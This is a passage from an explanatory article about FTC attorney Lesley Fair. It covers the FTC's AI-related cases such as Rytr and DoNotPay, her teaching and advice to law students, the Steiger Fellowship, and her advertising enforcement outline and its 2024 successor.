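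Section 5 is also a law about business practices, but some of the worst errors happen in police work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to mistaken face matches as of March 2026. Police held one of those arrested, Porcha Woodruff, for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

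The best argument for Fair's position is that Section 5 was available when no broader statute was. It allowed the FTC to make both companies delete algorithms as well as pictures, which took away part of what they had gained. That is useful against a company that breaks its promises or uses a careless system, but it does not resolve the critics' main question of whether stores should be allowed to identify shoppers by their faces at all.

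### Operation AI Comply and Rytr

On September 25, 2024, nine days after Levine's farewell to Fair, the FTC announced five AI cases as Operation AI Comply. The FTC's blog post opens with R2-D2, RoboCop and WALL-E, as Fair might have done, but it should not be counted as her work, given its date and the lack of a confirmed byline.

Three of the cases were against business opportunity schemes, which the post called "oldies but not-so-goodies". The FTC had named one of the defendants, Ascend Ecom, in its Automators complaint a year earlier as Automators' apparent latest partner. A fourth case was against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". The proposed order barred the company from claiming without evidence that it could replace a professional service. Commissioners approved that case 5–0, according to the FTC's news release, and Ferguson wrote a separate concurrence.

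The fifth case, against Rytr, divided the commissioners. Morrison Foerster's *FTC Rolls Out Targeted AI Enforcement* distinguished the "fairly standard" money-making schemes from the more novel theory that people were using an AI tool for illegal purposes. The FTC was concerned that Rytr's customers could use it to produce fake reviews. Ferguson and Holyoak rejected this theory in their dissent.

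In December 2025, with Ferguson as chairman, the Commission set aside the Rytr order. Companies still need evidence for their claims about AI, and a seller making Automators' promises in 2026 would face much the same legal risk. It is less clear how far the Commission will now go in challenging AI systems as unfair, or in holding toolmakers responsible for what their customers might do.

Fair's 2010 claim therefore holds up well for advertising, which is what she was discussing. Her broader 2023 statement is harder to defend, because a new Commission majority reversed the Rytr settlement even though the wording of Section 5 had not changed.

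## Teaching and speaking on advertising law

Fair became an adjunct professor at Catholic University's law school in 1984, before she joined the FTC even by the longest count of her service there. The Washington Campus lists her as a Distinguished Lecturer at the university. The law school's Student Bar Association named her Outstanding Adjunct Professor in 2007 and 2009.

In 2009 she also began teaching Consumer Protection Law at George Washington University's law school. She helped lead the part on independent regulatory agencies such as the FTC at The Washington Campus, which teaches business students how the federal government works. Those students were future managers, so they had more in common with the blog's readers than her law students did.

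Two of the favorite cases Fair named in her 2010 interview with Tushnet suggest what she liked in a teaching example. The one that affected her most was *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture*, which many American law students read in their first year. The store sold furniture on credit under terms that let it take back everything a customer had bought if she missed a payment on one item. Fair used to pass the store's boarded-up building on her commute.

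The other was *FTC v. QT, Inc.*, about a bracelet that supposedly relieved pain. Fair enjoyed the judge's use of an old joke about a man who snaps his fingers to keep elephants away and points out that there are no elephants around. Testimonials are flawed evidence for the same reason, since a customer who felt better after putting on the bracelet might have felt better anyway.

### Advice to students

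Tushnet noted that most law schools did not teach advertising law in 2010 and asked Fair which courses students should take instead. Fair suggested administrative law, trademarks and the First Amendment, but thought what students did outside class might matter more. They could get clinical experience, volunteer for a judge, intern for a state attorney general, or spend an afternoon a week taking complaints at a county consumer affairs office. She also told them to go to events that let law students in free and ask the lawyers there for advice, saying that few people find lawyers fascinating and those who are asked "can't shut up".

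Fair advised students who wanted to work on the government side to make their enthusiasm obvious. She suggested watching some late-night television and looking at annoying pop-up ads so they could answer her old interview question about ads.

This advice is practical and mostly free, but it takes time that a student who has to earn money over the summer may not have. The Janet D. Steiger Fellowship helps by paying law students to work for eight to ten weeks in the consumer protection offices of state attorneys general and similar agencies. The American Bar Association's Antitrust Law Section started the program in 2004 with the National Association of Attorneys General, according to Mitchell Hamline's *Interested in consumer protection law* (2022). It is named after the first woman to chair the FTC, who favored cooperation between state and federal enforcers.

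According to the ABA Antitrust Law Section's *Why should law students apply for a Steiger Fellowship* (2022), 43 offices took part in the summer of 2023 and each fellow received $6,000. That is $600 to $750 a week before tax. Fellows work under experienced assistant attorneys general on matters such as false advertising, data security and telemarketing, and meet fellows from other states in webinars.

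The ABA Antitrust Law Section's *Janet D. Steiger Fellowship* (2023), a flyer for the following summer, lists 537 former fellows, or about 27 for each summer since the program began. The program was still running in 2026, when Nebraska Law's *Montalvo selected for ABA’s Steiger Fellowship* (2026) reported hundreds of applicants. It is unknown how many of the 537 applied because of Fair's work with the program.

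### The "Advertising Enforcement" outline

Practicing lawyers were more likely to know Fair for her outline *Federal Trade Commission Advertising Enforcement*, a handout she was still revising in June 2019. It opens with a warning that it is a staff document, does not reflect the opinions of the Bureau or the FTC, and does not list every case.

The 2019 edition starts with the FTC's authority under its statute and the tests for deception and unfairness. It then covers remedies, from orders to stop a practice to civil penalties for breaking an earlier order. One remedy is "fencing-in", where an order can cover more than the conduct that led to the case. For example, the Zygon settlement extended to the company's future products.

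A section on substantiation comes next. If an ad claims a particular level of proof, the advertiser must have at least that much. Otherwise the FTC decides what counts as a reasonable basis by weighing six factors from a 1972 case against Pfizer:

- the type of claim
- the benefits if the claim is true
- the consequences if it is false
- how easy and expensive it would be to get the evidence
- the type of product
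- how much evidence experts in the field would consider reasonable

For health and safety claims, the agency has generally required scientific evidence, and sometimes randomized clinical trials.

Fair then explained who can be liable. An advertiser is responsible for every claim its ad reasonably conveys, even if it did not intend to mislead anyone and no one can prove that a customer was misled. An advertising agency is liable if it took an active part in preparing the ad and knew or should have known that it was deceptive. The agency does not have to repeat the client's research, but it cannot ignore obvious flaws in it.

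The outline then lists cases by subject, under 13 headings that include endorsements, "Made in USA" claims and unauthorized billing. None of the headings is about AI. Most entries consist of a name, a court or docket number, a date and a few words in parentheses.

### From rule to remedy

The entry on Cure Encapsulations, which sold a diet pill containing the plant extract garcinia cambogia, shows how a lawyer would use the outline. The section on endorsements contains the relevant rule, which is that an ad must disclose any connection between the endorser and the advertiser that consumers would not expect and that might affect how much they trust the endorsement. Under the next heading, on consumer reviews, Fair explained that the FTC had applied this rule to reviews falsely presented as independent.

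The case appears a few lines later, with its docket number in the federal court in Brooklyn and the date February 26, 2019. The FTC had charged the defendants with making deceptive claims about the pill and paying a website to post fake reviews on Amazon. The remedy was a "partially suspended $12.8 million judgment".

The cases around that entry have slightly different facts. UrthBox allegedly gave customers free products for positive reviews, a public relations firm allegedly reimbursed people who bought and reviewed a client's product, and relatives of a perfume company's officers allegedly posted reviews without revealing the connection. A lawyer whose client offers discounts for reviews can see which case is closest and look it up, but would learn little about Cure Encapsulations itself.

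According to the FTC's Business Blog post on the case, whose author is unconfirmed, the defendants had to email everyone who had bought the pills and attach a government fact sheet stating that garcinia cambogia has "little to no effect on weight loss". They also had to tell Amazon which reviews they had bought. Both requirements would probably worry a business owner. The post's lesson was that "bills-for-shills" reviews violate the FTC Act, and it referred readers to the agency's answers to common questions about endorsements.

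The outline describes the $12.8 million judgment as "partially suspended" but doesn't state how much the company had to pay up front. In *Fake Reviews, Real FTC Action*, the law firm Manatt explained that payment of $50,000 and some unpaid taxes would suspend the judgment. The outline's wording is accurate, but anyone using it to estimate what a similar case might cost a client would also need the order. The outline also doesn't mention that this was the FTC's first case over paid fake reviews on an independent retail site, which the agency emphasized in its news release.

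The two formats differ even more on Lumosity, a set of 40 online "brain training" games. Fair arranged the outline by legal point, so the case appears in more than one place. Under remedies, she uses it as an example of an order to notify customers, in this case about how to cancel automatic renewal in one step. Under endorsements, she uses it as an example of testimonials solicited through contests with significant prizes. The prizes included an iPad and a trip to San Francisco, according to ZwillGen's *FTC & State AG*.

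The blog post, the FTC's *Mind the gap* (2016), dealt with the main weakness in Lumosity's advertising. Users could watch their scores improve, but the FTC asked whether that showed better memory and focus in daily life or only more skill at the games. The question makes substantiation understandable to someone who has never heard of the Pfizer factors, and it applies to any company that measures one thing and advertises another. The post would not help a lawyer find a precedent on contest prizes. Fair's byline on it is unconfirmed, so this comparison is between her outline and the blog's style, not necessarily between two pieces she wrote.

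### Why the outline needed updating

An outline goes out of date faster than a report on a single case, because readers use it to find the current law. The 2019 edition of Fair's outline stated that a federal district court could order a company to repay consumers under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act. It listed many cases in which courts had done so, including a record $1.3 billion judgment against a group of online payday lenders. In April 2021 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in that same case, *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, that Section 13(b) allows only injunctions.

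Mudge, Kaufman and colleagues compiled the outline's successor, *FTC Consumer Protection Updates*, which lists the 2021 ruling first. The FTC had recovered $11.2 billion for consumers under Section 13(b) in the five years before the ruling. It can still seek money in other ways, but its administrative process is slower and requires it to prove more. A lawyer still using the 2019 edition could badly misjudge a client's risk.

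Mudge and the other compilers, all at the law firm BakerHostetler, produced their outline in 2024 because Fair's no longer seemed to be maintained. They dedicated it to her and to the FTC division where she had worked. It covers 2018 to 2024, which is consistent with her last widely available edition dating from June 2019.

The successor has 20 parts, including new ones on "dark patterns" (designs that trick people into choices) and cryptocurrency. It gives each case a paragraph, which makes the cases easier to follow than Fair's entries. But its table of contents has no part on substantiation, remedies or how to decide what an ad means, so it supplements her outline more than it replaces it.

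The longer entries can also be less exact about money. According to the successor, the tea company Teami "was also ordered to pay $15 million", but the FTC returned only a little over $930,000 to buyers. The difference suggests that most of the judgment was suspended. Fair usually noted such suspensions.

The successor also covers AI in a short entry under "Other FTC Updates" rather than in a part of its own. The entry is mostly about an April 2021 blog post in which the FTC warned that biased algorithms could violate Section 5 and two credit laws. One more sentence covers the "many additional blog posts" of 2023 and 2024. The FTC later removed its posts from those years, so lawyers who want to check the summary may need archived copies.

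### Talks and columns

Fair handed out the outline at continuing legal education conferences, where she gave a keynote reviewing the FTC's recent work. Mudge and colleagues wrote that many lawyers took a copy before they left, and that the worst fate for any other presenter was to speak after her. Her talk could focus on the few cases worth remembering because the handout could cover the rest.

She adapted the subject for other audiences. On a visit to Louisiana State University in spring 2017, she spoke about the mistakes that get public relations firms into trouble as online publicity and advertising become harder to tell apart. Her outline includes a relevant case against Reverb Communications, a firm hired by game developers. Its employees allegedly posted iTunes reviews while posing as ordinary customers. In a February 2020 episode of the podcast Our Curious Amalgam, she offered four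 tips for complying with established advertising principles.

Fair also wrote a monthly column for *Electronic Retailer*, a trade magazine for companies that, like Allstar, sell directly to consumers through television and the internet. The column could reach sellers who might never look at a government website. She was editor in chief of the American Bar Association's *Consumer Protection Update* and contributed four chapters to books on consumer protection law, according to Notre Dame Law School's *Presentation by Lesley Fair*. Legal Talk Network gives the same list in nearly the same words, so both probably used a biography that she or the FTC supplied.

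### Her reputation among lawyers

Mudge and Kaufman interviewed Fair for their BakerHostetler podcast, *AD Nauseam* (2025). The first part came out on July 10, and LanguaTalk lists the second, which is 38 minutes long, under July 29. The hosts asked, among other things, about the challenges that attorneys now face. BakerHostetler calls her a "national treasure" in its published descriptions but does not report her answers, so the descriptions don't show her views on the agency since she left.

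Nearly all the praise for Fair comes from lawyers who practice before the FTC or from her former colleagues there, such as Levine. They knew her work well, but they also had reasons to be kind, and a podcast about a guest's retirement is unlikely to include criticism. The two awards from Catholic University's students are more independent, although they concern her teaching rather than her influence on advertising law.

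Mudge and the others would hardly have compiled a new outline if lawyers had not been using the old one, so their effort is better evidence than their compliments. Law firms also relied on the blog. Manatt quoted the "bills-for-shills" line to explain why the Cure Encapsulations case mattered, and ZwillGen quoted the Lumosity post. Both firms credited the agency without mentioning Fair.
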